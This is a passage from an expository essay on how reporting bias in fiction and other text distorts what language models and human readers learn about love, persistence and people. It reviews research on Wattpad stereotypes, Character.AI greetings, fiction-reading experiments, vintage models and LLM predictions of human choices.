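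Still, higher ratings didn't always go with traditional portrayals. Stories with sexual or violent women also tended to be rated higher, though the link was weaker than for men portrayed the same way. Stories with beautiful or dependent women tended to be rated lower, and portraying women as submissive had almost no correlation with ratings. Fast and colleagues call the picture mixed. These are only correlations, and enjoying a violent hero is different from wanting to live with one, so the ratings don't show how such stories affect readers.

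Women used the stereotypes as often as men did. A model trained to guess an author's sex from the stereotypes in a story was right 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Men and women also associated individual verbs and adjectives with male or female characters in almost the same way, with a correlation of 0.98. Adding more books by women to balance a training set would therefore change very little, at least with writing like this.

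### Fan fiction and role-play since 2016

In *Archetypes and gender in fiction*, Beauregard, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) mapped character types across stories and found that female characters lean towards the heroic. But the heroic women were also more masculine than the other women, so the researchers concluded that the overall pattern still sustains traditional stereotypes.

Fan fiction, in which fans write new stories about existing characters, was the largest genre in the Wattpad collection, with more than a third of the stories. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), a study of the fiction people ask chatbots to write, classifies about half of the requests as fan fiction and over a quarter as sexually explicit. Both figures are probably too low, because the automatic classifier missed some cases.

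On Character.AI, users create characters for other people to chat with. Each character opens with a greeting its creator wrote, much like the first lines of a story. Lee and Joseph (2025), in *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI*, studied 2.1 million English-language greetings and looked for common themes in all but the longest. One of the most popular themes was trouble with a boyfriend or husband, who could be anything from supportive to jealous or abusive. In some versions, the user has to win the love of a toxic partner.

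Two graduate students also read samples of the greetings without knowing the purpose of the exercise. They judged the user less powerful than the other characters in 42.8% of their answers and more powerful in 16.8%. They judged the user more feminine than the others in 33.3% and less feminine in 9.7%. But the most popular romantic theme was a crush at school between two shy people, and Lee and Joseph describe these stories as typically innocent. Their sample may also contain too many popular characters and busy creators.

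*Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026) compares 1,468 of the most popular characters on the site with 1,000 chosen at random. Descriptions of the popular characters more often included an imbalance of power (26% versus 16%), unhealthy attachment, including jealousy and obsession (18% versus 9%), and violence or abuse (22% versus 12%).

One of the random characters comes with a romance plot. He is abusive and hates the user, but "you suddenly found a way to make him fall in love with you." The study covers only what creators wrote to set up their characters, so it doesn't show how the conversations went. A user may well have left the abusive boyfriend early on. If chats like these ever become training text, popular characters will contribute far more of it than random ones, because the typical popular character had taken part in about 29 million exchanges and the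 typical random one in about 800.

### Reporting bias

Text misrepresents life even when nobody makes anything up. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) introduced the term reporting bias for the gap between how often something happens and how often people write about it. The paper examined programs that collect general knowledge by reading, many of which were built on the assumption that a frequent statement was likely to be true of the world.

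In a trillion words of text from the web, "murdered" appeared nearly five times as often as "hugged" and almost four times as often as "breathed." "Won the race" appeared six times as often as "lost the race," although most races have one winner and many losers. "Was late" was about fifteen times as common as "was on time."

Gordon and Van Durme describe two habits that make communication better but make text a poor record of how often things happen. People leave out what their listener already knows, so they rarely mention that a man has two legs but may well mention that he has one. They also prefer to talk about what interests them, however rare it is.

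The paper contains no formula, but its idea fits into a short one:

$$s_i = \frac{f_i\,w_i}{\sum_j f_j\,w_j}$$

Here *f* is how often an event happens, *w* is how readily people write about it when it does, and *s* is its share of the text. The denominator sums over all the events being compared, so the shares add up to one. An event's share is therefore proportional to *f* times *w*. If *w* were the same for every event, it would cancel, and the text would accurately reflect how often each event happens relative to the others.

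Web text mentions plane crashes far more often than motorcycle crashes, relative to how often each happens. Gordon and Van Durme cite 83 plane crashes and 101,474 motorcycle crashes in the United States in 2006. The web text they studied mentioned plane crashes 603,933 times and motorcycle crashes 269,158 times, or about 7,300 mentions for each plane crash and fewer than three for each motorcycle crash. The ratio between these rates is roughly 2,700. The comparison is crude because the web pages discuss crashes in other years and countries, but even a tenfold error would leave a ratio of about 270.

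In fiction, the weights also reflect what writers like to imagine and what readers like to read. A Wattpad writer who notices that arrogant heroes earn high ratings has a reason to write another. The formula cannot account for things that never happen. Vampires have a real frequency of zero, so no weight can produce the 6,936 vampire stories in the Wattpad collection. The formula works better for events that happen in both life and fiction, such as being turned down.

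### An invented example: persistence after a refusal

Suppose 100 people confess their love and are refused. Ninety-five accept the answer and leave, four persist and stay unwelcome, and one persists and is eventually loved in return. These numbers are invented to show how the formula works.

Suppose we weight each outcome of a romantic refusal by how likely people are to write about it. Going home disappointed makes a poor story, so it gets a weight of 1. A refusal that turns into a marriage is the plot of many romances, so it gets 50. Unwelcome persistence sometimes makes a thriller or an angry post, so it gets 5.

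| After the refusal | Real cases | Writing weight | Cases × weight | Share of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves | 95 | 1 | 95 | 58% |
| Persists and is loved | 1 | 50 | 50 | 30% |
| Persists and stays unwelcome | 4 | 5 | 20 | 12% |

Persistence after a refusal succeeds in one case out of five (20%) in real life, but in 50 cases out of 70 (71%) in the text. Someone who learned about love only from this text would conclude that a refusal is usually worth challenging, when four times out of five the other person would still want to be left alone.

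Persistence also looks much more common than it is. Only 5% of people who are refused actually persist, but they take up 42% of the text. A model could therefore learn that people often persist and that they are often right to do so.

These accounts could all be true. The distortion comes entirely from which cases people choose to write about, so fact-checking the stories would not remove it. The text also includes the 95 people who left, but they don't affect the 71% because they never tested whether persistence works.

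A ratio makes it easier to see where the 71% comes from:

$$\frac{\text{loved}}{\text{unwelcome}} = \frac{1}{4}\times\frac{50}{5} = \frac{5}{2}$$

The real odds are four to one against persistence succeeding. But people are ten times as likely to write about a success as about a failure, so in written accounts the odds are five to two in favour. If people wrote about both twice as often, there would be more text about persistence, but the odds in it would stay the same because they depend only on the ratio between the two rates.

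A story's genre can push the ratio much higher. *Computing the Formal and Institutional Boundaries of Contemporary Genre and Literary Fiction* (2025), which compares several kinds of recent novels, describes romances as ending with a happy couple. A persistent hero in such a book has to succeed, and only his rivals can stay unwelcome. If that lowered the weight for unwelcome persistence from 5 to 0.5, persistence would succeed in 96% of written cases.

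The same comparison found fewer events in romance novels than in mysteries or science fiction, possibly because romances give more space to the main character's inner life. Novels portray inner life better than they portray the odds of success.

Nobody has measured the real weights for refusals, so the true figure for persistence could be higher or lower than 20%. We can be fairly confident about the direction of the bias in romance, given how romance stories end. The direction is much less certain for text as a whole, which also includes police reports and advice columns.

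### Why more of the same text does not help

Collecting more stories reduces random error but doesn't correct for writers' preferences. With 70 written cases of persistence, chance could easily move the success rate 5 points in either direction. With 7,000, the usual margin shrinks to about half a point, but the estimate stays near the same wrong figure, 71%, because the new stories come from writers with the same preferences.

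Pretraining also rewards the wrong answer, because it trains a model to predict text rather than real outcomes. The loss described earlier, which measures how badly a model predicts words, also applies to the outcome of each written case of persistence. A model that gives success a probability of 71%, its frequency in the written cases, has an average loss of 0.60. A model that gives it the true probability of 20% has a loss of 1.21, about twice as high. If persistence is the only clue to the outcome in a passage, training will push a model towards 71% even if it has learned the true rate.

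Experiments with language models offer some support for this. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) examines how well models separate likely events from unlikely and impossible ones. It suggests that models have trouble with unlikely events because text overrepresents them, which makes them seem as probable as ordinary ones. A model like this could easily be wrong about whether a rejected suitor will get a second date, for example. Impossible events hardly appear in text, and models correctly rate them as improbable.

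However, in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) found that the very large models of the time, such as GPT-3 and PaLM, overcame some of the bias that arises because writers leave out the obvious. They asked models for the typical colour of various objects. Writers rarely mention that a banana is yellow, and earlier studies had found that small models made this sort of bias worse. The very large models had evidently learned more than which words most often appear side by side.

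*Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) found that models connecting images with text did badly at counting objects and at describing where one object is in relation to another. People who caption photographs seldom include either kind of information. In one collection of two billion captioned images, only about 0.1% of the captions described where one object was in relation to another. Neither more data nor a larger model fixed the problem, because the people writing the captions still had the same habits. Captions translated from other languages did not help either.

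The two results are compatible. The colour of a banana is a fixed fact that somebody has written down plainly, perhaps in a children's book, and a large enough model can learn from that sentence and give it due weight. No other document records where the cat is in a particular photograph. How often persistence succeeds after a refusal is probably an intermediate case. Psychologists and crime surveys have collected relevant figures, and a model may have been trained on some, but they are a tiny amount of text compared with love stories. Neither experiment tested what models believe about love, and today's largest language models may do better than those of 2022.

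### Other genres and knowledge of genre

Gordon and Van Durme note that reporting bias varies by genre. Adding another genre to a collection of romances can therefore shift the average in a way that adding more romances can't.

Suppose a developer adds posts from an advice forum, where people mostly write about suitors who won't leave them alone, and that successful persistence has a weight of 5 there and unwelcome persistence a weight of 20 (these numbers are also invented). Persistence then succeeds in about 6% of the forum's cases, which is also misleading, but in the opposite direction from the romances. With equal numbers of cases from both sources, the success rate would be 39%. About 22% of the cases would have to come from romances to produce the true rate of 20%, and the developer could work out that proportion only by already knowing the true rate. Using varied sources reduces the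 distortion from any one genre, but it doesn't guarantee an accurate picture.

Anyone who knew the weights could correct the romances directly. Dividing the 50 successes by 50 and the 20 failures by 5 gives one success and four failures again. The weights have to come from outside the stories, such as from a survey asking a random group of people what happened the last time someone turned them down. Fast and colleagues proposed something similar for Augur's hissing cats, using paid workers to correct for the drama. That should work for cats, but workers judging love affairs may have learned some of their own expectations from novels.

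Text also contains clues to what is normal besides how often things are mentioned. Gordon and Van Durme point to sentences about unexpected events, such as "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break." The "but" implies that dropped glasses usually break. Similarly, "she had said no, but he still kept calling" implies that most people would have stopped. A model that picks up on such clues can use a story about one person who stayed to learn something about the 95 who left. The method won't produce exact rates. It also depends on the writer treating persistence as surprising, and a romance writer may instead present it as what a man in love would do.

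Asking people directly for what they usually leave out is more dependable. When Kamath and colleagues compared captions of the same photographs, instructions that asked for more detail produced two to three times as many counts and descriptions of position. Models improved when they were trained on descriptions that included this information. The equivalent for refusals would be to ask ordinary people to write about times they were turned down, went home and got over it.

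Knowledge of genre is a different kind of remedy because it doesn't require changing the stories. A model that has learned that the 71% figure belongs to romances is less likely to apply it when advising someone about their own life.

Some fiction comes with unusually good information about its genre. *Trigger Warnings* (2022) describes how writers label their work on Archive of Our Own, a fan fiction site that then held about eight million works. Writers give each story an age rating, list its romantic or sexual relationships, and can add warnings about content such as violence. Readers can also search by plot tags, and *AI Fiction in the Wild* mentions "Enemies to Lovers" as an example. If this tag appeared at the top of a story, a model would have good reason to treat the couple's early hostility as a plot convention.

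The labels can be missing, because writers can decline to use the site's standard warnings and copying only the story into a training set drops the tags. Even a perfect label would identify only the kind of story. It could stop a model from assuming that a real refusal is as likely to be reversed as one in a romance, but the model would still need evidence from real people to learn how often they change their minds.

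## What the same books do to human readers

People learn about love from novels too, and they usually know that the stories are invented. If human readers can gain insight from fiction without absorbing its mistakes, a machine might be able to do the same. Psychologists have looked for both the insight and the mistakes in readers, but nearly always in separate studies.

### Literary fiction and photographs of eyes

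The best-known evidence that books give readers insight into people comes from a 2013 *Science* paper by David Kidd and Emanuele Castano, annotated for students in Science in the Classroom's *A point to reading*. They argued that literary fiction leaves characters' motives unclear, so readers have to work out what the characters think and feel. They suspected that popular fiction such as romance, whose characters are more predictable, may only confirm what readers already expect.

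They ran five experiments with between 69 and 356 people. Depending on the experiment, each person read a short piece of literary fiction, popular fiction or nonfiction, or read nothing. In four of the experiments, participants then took the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, in which they looked at 36 photographs of people's eyes and chose which of four words described what each person was feeling. Those who had read literary fiction scored higher. Two experiments also included a task about a character's false belief. What participants had read made no difference on this task, possibly because hardly anyone made mistakes.

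In the four experiments that compared literary with popular fiction, the published statistics imply a gap of between a third and a half of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores are spread. That would be a remarkably large effect for a few pages of reading. *The Effect of Reading a Short Passage of Literary Fiction* (2018), by the sceptics van Kuijk, Verkoeijen and colleagues, lists figures that correspond to p-values of about 0.058, 0.048, 0.040 and 0.014. A p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the type of story made no difference, and psychologists conventionally accept anything below 0.05. A real effect should mostly produce values well below that threshold, but three of these four are close to it. This can happen when researchers try several analyses and report the ones that work, though it doesn't prove that anyone did so here.

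Attempts to repeat Kidd and Castano's result have mostly failed. *Does reading a single passage of literary fiction really improve theory of mind?* (Panero and colleagues, 2016) combined data from three research groups, with 792 participants in total, and found no advantage for literary fiction over popular fiction, nonfiction or no reading. Kidd and Castano objected, among other things, that the groups had included people who never read the texts. In *No support for the claim that literary fiction uniquely and immediately improves theory of mind*, Panero's team replied that Kidd and Castano's own reanalysis of the data had also failed to reproduce the original pattern. Kidd and Castano's study also failed to replicate when a large project repeated 21 social science experiments from *Science* and *Nature*. Eight of the 21 failed, according to the Center for Open Science's *Do social science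 research findings published in Nature and Science replicate?* (2018).

Van Kuijk's team repeated the experiment with more success, and their results, from a final sample of 393 people, largely agreed with the original. But they had already analysed the same experiment for a Dutch journal, using different rules about whom to exclude, and had found no effect.

Dodell-Feder and Tamir (2018), in *Fiction reading has a small positive impact on social cognition*, pooled 14 studies with random assignment, some of them unpublished. They expressed each result as an effect size:

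$$g = \frac{\text{average score with fiction} - \text{average score without}}{\text{standard deviation of the scores}}$$

After a small correction for sample size, the average was 0.15, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.29. If we picked one person at random from each group, the fiction reader would have the higher score about 54% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. On the eyes test, a difference of 0.15 amounts to less than one extra correct answer out of 36 photographs.

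Even this small average is fragile, because leaving out any one of four studies pushes its p-value just above 0.05. It also provides very little evidence about romance, because Dodell-Feder and Tamir used only the literary results from studies that had tested both literary and popular fiction. They estimate that a new experiment would need 551 people per group to have a good chance of detecting an effect this small, and most of Kidd and Castano's experiments had far fewer.

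A later analysis, *Cognitive Effects and Correlates of Reading Fiction* (Wimmer, Currie and colleagues, 2024), gives a more reliable average. It pooled 70 experiments and found an average benefit of 0.14, and no single study changed that figure much. The benefit was 0.23 when the comparison group read nothing but only 0.10 when it read nonfiction, so some of it may come from reading of any kind. The benefit was statistically reliable for empathy and understanding other minds, but not for moral judgement or attitudes to other social groups. Fiction may therefore make people slightly better at telling what someone feels without changing how they judge or treat that person.

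*Empathy and perspective-taking in literary fiction* (Chang, 2026) reports a higher average of 0.23. But it pools only 12 studies and includes texts written to teach moral behaviour as well as literary fiction, so the estimate from 70 experiments deserves more weight.

### Longer reading

Most of these experiments used a single short text. If reading it helps at all, it may do so by priming, meaning that a story about people's feelings makes readers more inclined to think about feelings for a few minutes. Lasting insight should require more reading. Dodell-Feder and Tamir had some reason to expect larger effects from more reading, because the one study in their collection that assigned a whole book produced some of the largest effects.

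In *The Impact of Fiction Reading on Social Outcomes* (2023), Dodell-Feder, Liu and colleagues tested this over four weeks. They randomly assigned young adults to read fiction or nonfiction for 45 minutes a day, five days a week, or to give up reading for pleasure. The fiction was mostly classic literature, and the nonfiction covered subjects such as natural science. Participants then took tests of theory of mind and empathy, and answered questions about their social lives, including loneliness. The researchers could use the results of 210 people.

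After up to fifteen hours with novels and stories, the fiction readers did no better than the other groups on any of these outcomes. Oddly, the nonfiction readers scored higher on empathy than those who gave up reading. The trial had only about 70 people per group, so it could easily have missed an effect of 0.15, but its results make a large benefit from a month of novels unlikely.

Two further experiments had similar results. In *The effects of reading narrative fiction on social and moral cognition*, Wimmer, Currie and colleagues (2022) first gave 340 people a short text, then had another 104 people read a whole book over seven days. Some texts were fiction, some were true stories, and some were nonfiction without a story. The type of text made no difference, even when the researchers tested the book readers again a week later.

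People who have read a lot of fiction over their lives do tend to score higher. Wimmer and colleagues' 2024 analysis of 114 correlational studies puts the correlation with cognitive skills at 0.16, so differences in reading account for less than 3% of the differences in scores. The link was strongest for verbal ability. Panero's team also found a link with lifetime reading, in the same participants whose scores were not affected by reading a single story. The correlation doesn't show what causes what. A lifetime of novels may slowly teach people about each other, or people who are curious about others may read more novels. A good vocabulary may also help with both, since the eyes test requires choosing between words for feelings.

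### Learning false facts

The evidence that readers pick up mistakes from fiction is easier to interpret, at least for plain facts. In *Learning errors from fiction* (2006), the psychologists Elizabeth Marsh and Lisa Fazio had students read short stories that made claims about the world, some of them false. A character might mention in passing that St Petersburg is the capital of Russia. When the students later took a general knowledge test, they gave wrong answers from the stories even to fairly easy questions.

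Marsh and Fazio then tried to prevent this. Warning students that the stories might contain errors did not help, and neither did making the stories easier to read, which should have freed attention for spotting mistakes. When students had to press a key each time they noticed an error, they relied on the errors less, but still somewhat. Readers can evidently check a story as they read, but they don't normally bother.

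Wimmer and colleagues cite several other experiments in which readers learned false information from fiction even though they knew that novelists do not always stick to the truth. One explanation in their review is that people remember a claim but forget its source. For example, someone may vaguely remember the claim that jealous men make devoted husbands but not whether it came from a cousin or a novel.

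The experiments on facts show that knowing a story is invented does not by itself stop people from learning from it. But a fact about a capital city is much simpler than a belief about men. People also have less reason to defend the fact, and their own experience rarely contradicts it. We would need separate evidence to know whether people learn bad lessons about love in the same way.

### Stalking in films and condoms in romances

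Julia Lippman, then at the University of Michigan, studied films in which a man keeps pursuing a woman. She said in Gant News that she wanted to know whether films shape our sense of when pursuit stops being flattering and becomes frightening. According to The Mary Sue's *Study Shows Some Romantic Comedies May Perpetuate Stalking Myths*, she had 426 women watch a half-hour version of one of six films. *There's Something About Mary* and *Management* treat pursuit as romantic, while *Enough* and *Sleeping with the Enemy* treat it as terrifying. The other two films were about penguins and migrating birds. The women then answered questions about stalking myths, false beliefs that make stalking seem harmless or excusable.

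Lippman found that romantic portrayals in films could strengthen these myths and threatening ones could weaken them, according to NNEDV, an American organisation that campaigns against domestic violence. The Mary Sue describes the romantic films as making only some women more tolerant of the myths. The women also answered soon after watching, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the effect lasted or would change what anyone did about a real stalker.

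Films like these also teach that persistence works. *Stalking on the Screen* (MacArthur, 2012) analysed how films portray pursuers and found that those who engaged in unwanted pursuit were more likely to come across badly than those who did not, but also won over their love interest more often. The invented figures for romantic refusals in the previous section illustrated the same pattern.

*Love Means Never Having to Be Careful* (2000), by Amanda Diekman, Mary McDonald and Wendi Gardner, examines romance novels and safe sex. It has a correlational part and an experimental part, which news reports often conflate. In the correlational part, a survey, women who read more romances had more negative attitudes to condoms (Medical Xpress, *Women still in grip of idealized love and sex*, 2011), although they understood that the books were fiction and that spontaneous sex is never free of risk. The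 romances may have caused the attitudes, but women who already disliked condoms may also have enjoyed the books more.

The experiment avoids this problem. OnFiction (2010) explains that women read excerpts from romances once a week for three weeks, and that the researchers randomly assigned them either the usual kind of love scene or scenes altered to mention condoms. The women who read the altered scenes came away with a more positive view of condoms. They were also slightly more inclined to use them, according to Gizmodo. The Independent's *Safe-sex warnings sought on Mills & Boon romances* gives the number of women as 150.

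This comparison can't establish that ordinary romances make attitudes worse, because the difference may come entirely from the improvement among the women who read about condoms. Still, it is the most encouraging result here for anyone hoping to separate insight from distortion. The altered scene can show just as much desire between the couple, and teach the reader just as much about it, without the carelessness about condoms. Jealousy would be harder to edit out, because a story in which the hero's jealousy proves his love may need a different plot, while a condom can be added in a sentence.

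No experiment described here measured both effects in the same readers. The eyes test measures a skill, and Lippman's questions measured beliefs. Researchers could test for both effects directly by giving one group an ordinary romance and another the same romance with a more realistic ending, then comparing each group's understanding of other people and beliefs about persistence.

### Nussbaum and Currie

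In *Love's Knowledge* (1990), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum argues that moral knowledge depends on perception, by which she means seeing what a particular person needs in a particular situation and responding with the right feelings. General rules leave out too much. Novelists such as Henry James describe people in the detail this perception requires, so reading them attentively is practice in noticing people. Nussbaum would therefore not expect a quiz about eyes to capture what novels teach.

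Nussbaum also thinks reading has an advantage over life. We care what happens to characters but have no claim on them and nothing to gain from them, so our own jealousy does not stop us from understanding theirs. She does not extend this praise to every novel. In *Poetic Justice* (1995), which recommends novels to citizens and judges, she expects readers to assess a book's moral outlook critically and compare their responses with other people's.

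Gregory Currie, a philosopher at the University of York, doubts that we learn nearly as much as this. In *Does Great Literature Make Us Better?* (2013), an essay for *The New York Times*, he pointed out that the claim that literature improves people is about cause and effect, so it needs evidence. He thought its supporters had seldom looked for any. *Imagining and Knowing* (2020) develops the argument. A novel can make us feel strongly that we have understood jealousy, whether or not it is right about jealousy. A novelist with a false theory of love can still win prizes, whereas science has procedures for finding errors.

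Currie even considers whether fiction does harm. People who feel they have behaved well sometimes allow themselves to behave worse afterwards, and Wimmer and colleagues cite his suggestion that feeling for fictional characters may likewise leave readers with less empathy to offer. This is speculation, as is the hope that it leaves them with more. Their review also mentions experiments in which stories reduced prejudice, along with an objection by the philosophers Kris Goffin and Stacie Friend that other stories may still increase it. Goffin and Friend think harmful effects are more likely.

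Nussbaum and Currie disagree mainly about what follows from reading James. James may describe a jealous mind very accurately, and a reader may still finish the book and treat a jealous friend no better than before. Nussbaum's best reply to the experiments is that reading a few pages and taking a test of facial expressions have little to do with reading a great novel attentively. That is fair, but she also believes that attentive reading carries over into life, and Currie is right to ask for evidence of that. He has since helped to collect some, in the 2024 analysis that he lists among his joint work in *Papers on learning from fiction*. Its average of 0.14 gives a little support to the view he had doubted.

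Much of this dispute would not arise for a language model. Nussbaum's reader needs to pay attention and feel something, whereas a model can learn to reproduce James's descriptions of jealousy without doing either. Those descriptions will be accurate only if James is right about jealousy, but they will be equally fluent either way.

### What romance readers use the books for

Experiments tend to treat readers as passive. For *Reading the Romance* (1984), the American scholar Janice Radway instead asked women in a Midwestern town, who bought their romances on the advice of the same bookseller, what they did with the books. Many of them spent their days looking after husbands and children, and they valued reading partly because it gave them time when nobody could ask them for anything. The plot mattered too, but a book could give a woman an hour to herself even if its hero didn't appeal to her.

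The women were also choosy. They liked intelligent heroines and heroes who turned out to be tender, and they disliked books with too much cruelty. They knew that the love stories were fantasies, but they believed that the historical and geographical details were accurate and were proud of what they had learned from them. Given Marsh and Fazio's results, these details are where readers would most easily pick up false facts.

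A reader can use a book for her own purposes and still absorb some of its assumptions. In a typical romance, the hero is cold or even brutal at first, and the heroine later discovers that he loved her all along. Radway worried that this taught women to see a man's bad behaviour as a sign of hidden affection, which might make an unhappy marriage easier to put up with.

Romance readers often object to this worry. Teach Me Tonight's *The Real-Life Effects of Fiction* (2010), a post on a romance fiction blog, discusses Diekman's study and mentions many readers who enjoy alpha males and werewolves in books but would not want a relationship with one. There is no reason to doubt them, but such obvious fantasies are easy to reject in real life. The survey about condoms suggests that readers may be less alert to an assumption that the book never draws attention to.

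### A reader's checks and a model's

A woman who reads about a jealous hero has usually known a few jealous people, so she can compare him with her father or a former boyfriend. If she starts seeing a man like him, her friends will tell her what they think. Other people also react when a reader acts on a bad lesson from a book. If a man keeps phoning a woman after she has turned him down, her brother or the police may tell him to stop.

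A language model has no such acquaintances during pretraining. The nearest substitute is other text, such as advice columns and court reports that contradict the romances, though these have their own reporting biases.

Post-training adds the judgement of real people, but raters normally see only the answer, not what happened to the person who followed the advice. A warm, hopeful reply about winning back an ex may get a high rating and still lead to months of unwanted phone calls. Users can tell an assistant how things went, and it can use that information for the rest of the conversation, but the underlying model stays the same unless the developer later trains it on such reports. An assistant with web search can also look up a crime survey if it recognises the need for one.

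Human readers can also protect themselves by choosing what they read, which a model can't do. The women in Radway's study could avoid a brutal hero or put the book down, but pretraining covers every page of every book in the collection. A model is also trained on far more books than a person could read. At one novel a week, a person would need about 1,100 years to read the roughly 57,000 works of fiction counted in the training data for Meta's 2023 model.

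Readers also know from the cover that they are reading a novel. A model may have to infer this from the writing, which is easy for a whole romance but harder for a short extract.

Even a perfect label might not stop a model from learning errors from fiction. The students Marsh and Fazio studied knew they were reading stories, and they still learned the errors after a warning. They learned fewer when they looked for mistakes as they read. Ordinary pretraining has no equivalent step, because it adjusts the model to predict a false sentence in the same way as a true one. A finished model can examine a claim when asked, and it can review its own draft before answering, but by then it has already learned from the novels. Unless it can consult an outside source, it has to judge them using what it learned from the rest of its training.

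## What models get wrong about people

We need something to compare a model's picture of people with before we can call it distorted. The right comparison depends on the kind of mistake, and "distorted" covers at least four kinds.

### Four meanings of "distorted"

A model can be wrong about how often something happens. For example, it would misjudge how often persistent suitors succeed if it relied on romantic fiction. A survey can reveal this kind of mistake.

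A model can also be wrong about causes. It may correctly estimate how many husbands are jealous and how many are devoted, and still treat jealousy as a product of devotion. To check this, researchers would have to follow couples over time and see whether jealousy grows with affection or with something else, such as drinking or a lost job. This matters for advice, because a woman who takes her husband's jealousy as proof of love is less likely to worry when it gets worse.

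A model can get a group's average right and still make a different error, which is to reduce the group to a type. If a hundred widows were asked whether they would marry again, on a scale from 1 (certainly not) to 5 (certainly), half might answer 1 and half 5. A model that plays a widow and answers 3 every time would match their average exactly but resemble none of them. To catch this error, researchers have to compare the spread of the answers as well as the average.

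Finally, a model can absorb a norm that some people reject. From enough family sagas, it might learn that a daughter should give up a man her parents dislike. Even if a survey measured how many people agree and a long study found whether the daughters who obeyed were happier, two people could accept both results and still disagree about what a daughter owes her parents. Cultures and periods have long disagreed about this too. A developer therefore takes a side whether they remove the norm as a distortion or leave it in.

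A single sentence can combine several distortions. "A real man doesn't take no for an answer" reduces men to a type, implies that persistence works, and recommends it. Data could refute the first two parts without refuting the recommendation.

### Models trained only on old text

The problem of norms is easy to see in a model trained only on old text. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, call such systems "vintage" language models, a phrase they credit to Owain Evans. Their own model has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, according to its download page, talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*. TypewriterLM, which Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Language Model from 1913*, is about half that size, and its training text stops at 1913. Neither model's training text should contain anything written about love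 or marriage in the past 95 years.

Models trained on old text also learn its prejudices. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained from scratch on Polish text from before 1918. The researchers gave two of them the phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia," a common topic in newspapers of the period, and both continued it as a newspaper column. The smaller model produced a stock figure of antisemitic writing, a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness and is unfit for public office. The larger one imitated a population report with inconsistent figures, giving 700,000 foreign Jews in one place and only 82,000 in the whole province three lines away.

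Anyone can reject those two figures without looking up a census, because they contradict each other. The tavern-keeper reduces a group to a type. The contempt behind him is a norm, which almost everyone who uses the model today will reject. The researchers chose not to suppress it, because a historian studying the prejudice needs a model that reproduces it. The same paragraph would be a serious fault in an assistant. The paragraph is also only one sample, from a prompt that named the topic. When the larger model received a neutral opening, "We are informed from Warsaw that," it continued with a birth notice. The antisemitic column therefore shows that the model can express this prejudice, but not how often it would do so unprompted.

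Even a model that imitated old text perfectly would not perfectly imitate the people who lived then. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, warns that the written record is a biased sample of past behaviour. A housemaid's opinion of marriage was much less likely to be printed than her employer's. *Chronologic* also suggests that a model trained on everything from a period may be unable to write from any particular social position within it. The test therefore asks models to answer as a specific kind of person, such as an American fashion writer in the 1870s, and checks the answers for accuracy, social perspective and style.

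Post-training can add further distortions. The chat version of talkie learned to answer questions partly from etiquette and letter-writing manuals, which describe how people were supposed to behave more than how they did. A language model, probably a modern one, then judged its answers during further training, which may have introduced some modern taste. Luo and colleagues restricted their model's example answers to words found in the historical sources. This should keep out modern vocabulary, but it is less effective against modern opinions, most of which a writer in 1913 had the words to express.

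### Expecting people to be rational

Frequencies are easier to check, and psychologists have unusually good data on one kind of decision, the choice between gambles. Someone might have to choose between $5 for certain and an even chance of winning $12. The expected value of a gamble is the average payoff over many plays:

$$\text{EV} = \sum_i p_i\,r_i$$

Here *p* is the probability of each outcome and *r* is the payoff. The gamble is worth $6 on average, so a person who cared only about expected value would take it, but many people take the $5 instead.

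In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked five models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, to predict what a participant would choose in 9,831 problems like this one, each answered by at least 15 people. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with always choosing the higher expected value. People's actual choices had a correlation of 0.48 with that same rule. GPT-4o's predictions matched people's choices only moderately, with a correlation of 0.61.

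Part of this gap could come from asking the models to predict one person's choice. If 60% of people take the better gamble in every problem, the best guess for any one person is always that they will take it. Even a forecaster who understood people perfectly would then predict choices far more rational than the ones people make. But Liu and colleagues also asked the models what proportion of people would choose each option, which avoids this problem, and the predictions followed expected value almost as closely.

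The assumption depends heavily on how the model reaches its answer. Without step-by-step reasoning, the correlation between GPT-4o's predictions and expected value was just 0.28. A closely related model, GPT-4-Turbo, seemed to ignore the probabilities in some of its quick answers. A model that works through a gamble will calculate the expected values, and it may then assume the person would reach the same result. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, its predictions were less rational and closer to what the human participants had done.

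People make the same mistake about each other. In an earlier experiment, participants looked at 47 choices between sets of sweets and ranked them by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular sweet. For example, someone who picks that sweet over two others presumably likes it a lot. The participants' rankings had a correlation of 0.98 with a theory of rational choice. GPT-4o's rankings had a correlation of 0.97 with the participants' rankings, and 0.87 when the items were electric shocks instead of sweets.

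So the models reflected people's beliefs about human behavior fairly accurately, but were less accurate about the behavior itself. Ordinary users would have trouble noticing the difference, because an assistant that shares their assumptions about other people will seem to understand those people.

Liu and colleagues suggest two causes. Writers and editors remove mistakes from books, articles and blog posts before publication, so the training text may make people look more logical than they are. The people who rate answers during post-training may also reward what they expect of a model, which may not match how people behave. Liu and colleagues tested neither idea. They did not examine the models before post-training and had no control over the training text.

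Fiction is an unlikely source of this error, because many plots depend on characters who gamble away estates or propose to people they have known for a weekend. But novelists seldom state the odds, so a model may not connect these characters with a problem about dollars and probabilities. For the same reason, we can't assume that the error carries over to love. If it does, an assistant might advise a woman who keeps going back to a frightening man as though she only needed to weigh the pros and cons. The five models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may well predict people's choices about gambles differently.

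### Answering on behalf of a group

Some researchers and companies want to use models in place of human survey respondents. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) found that groups of models were more cooperative and more alike than human society, which is one reason for caution. That result concerns the models' own behaviour, but it would matter in a simulated village, which might have too little conflict.

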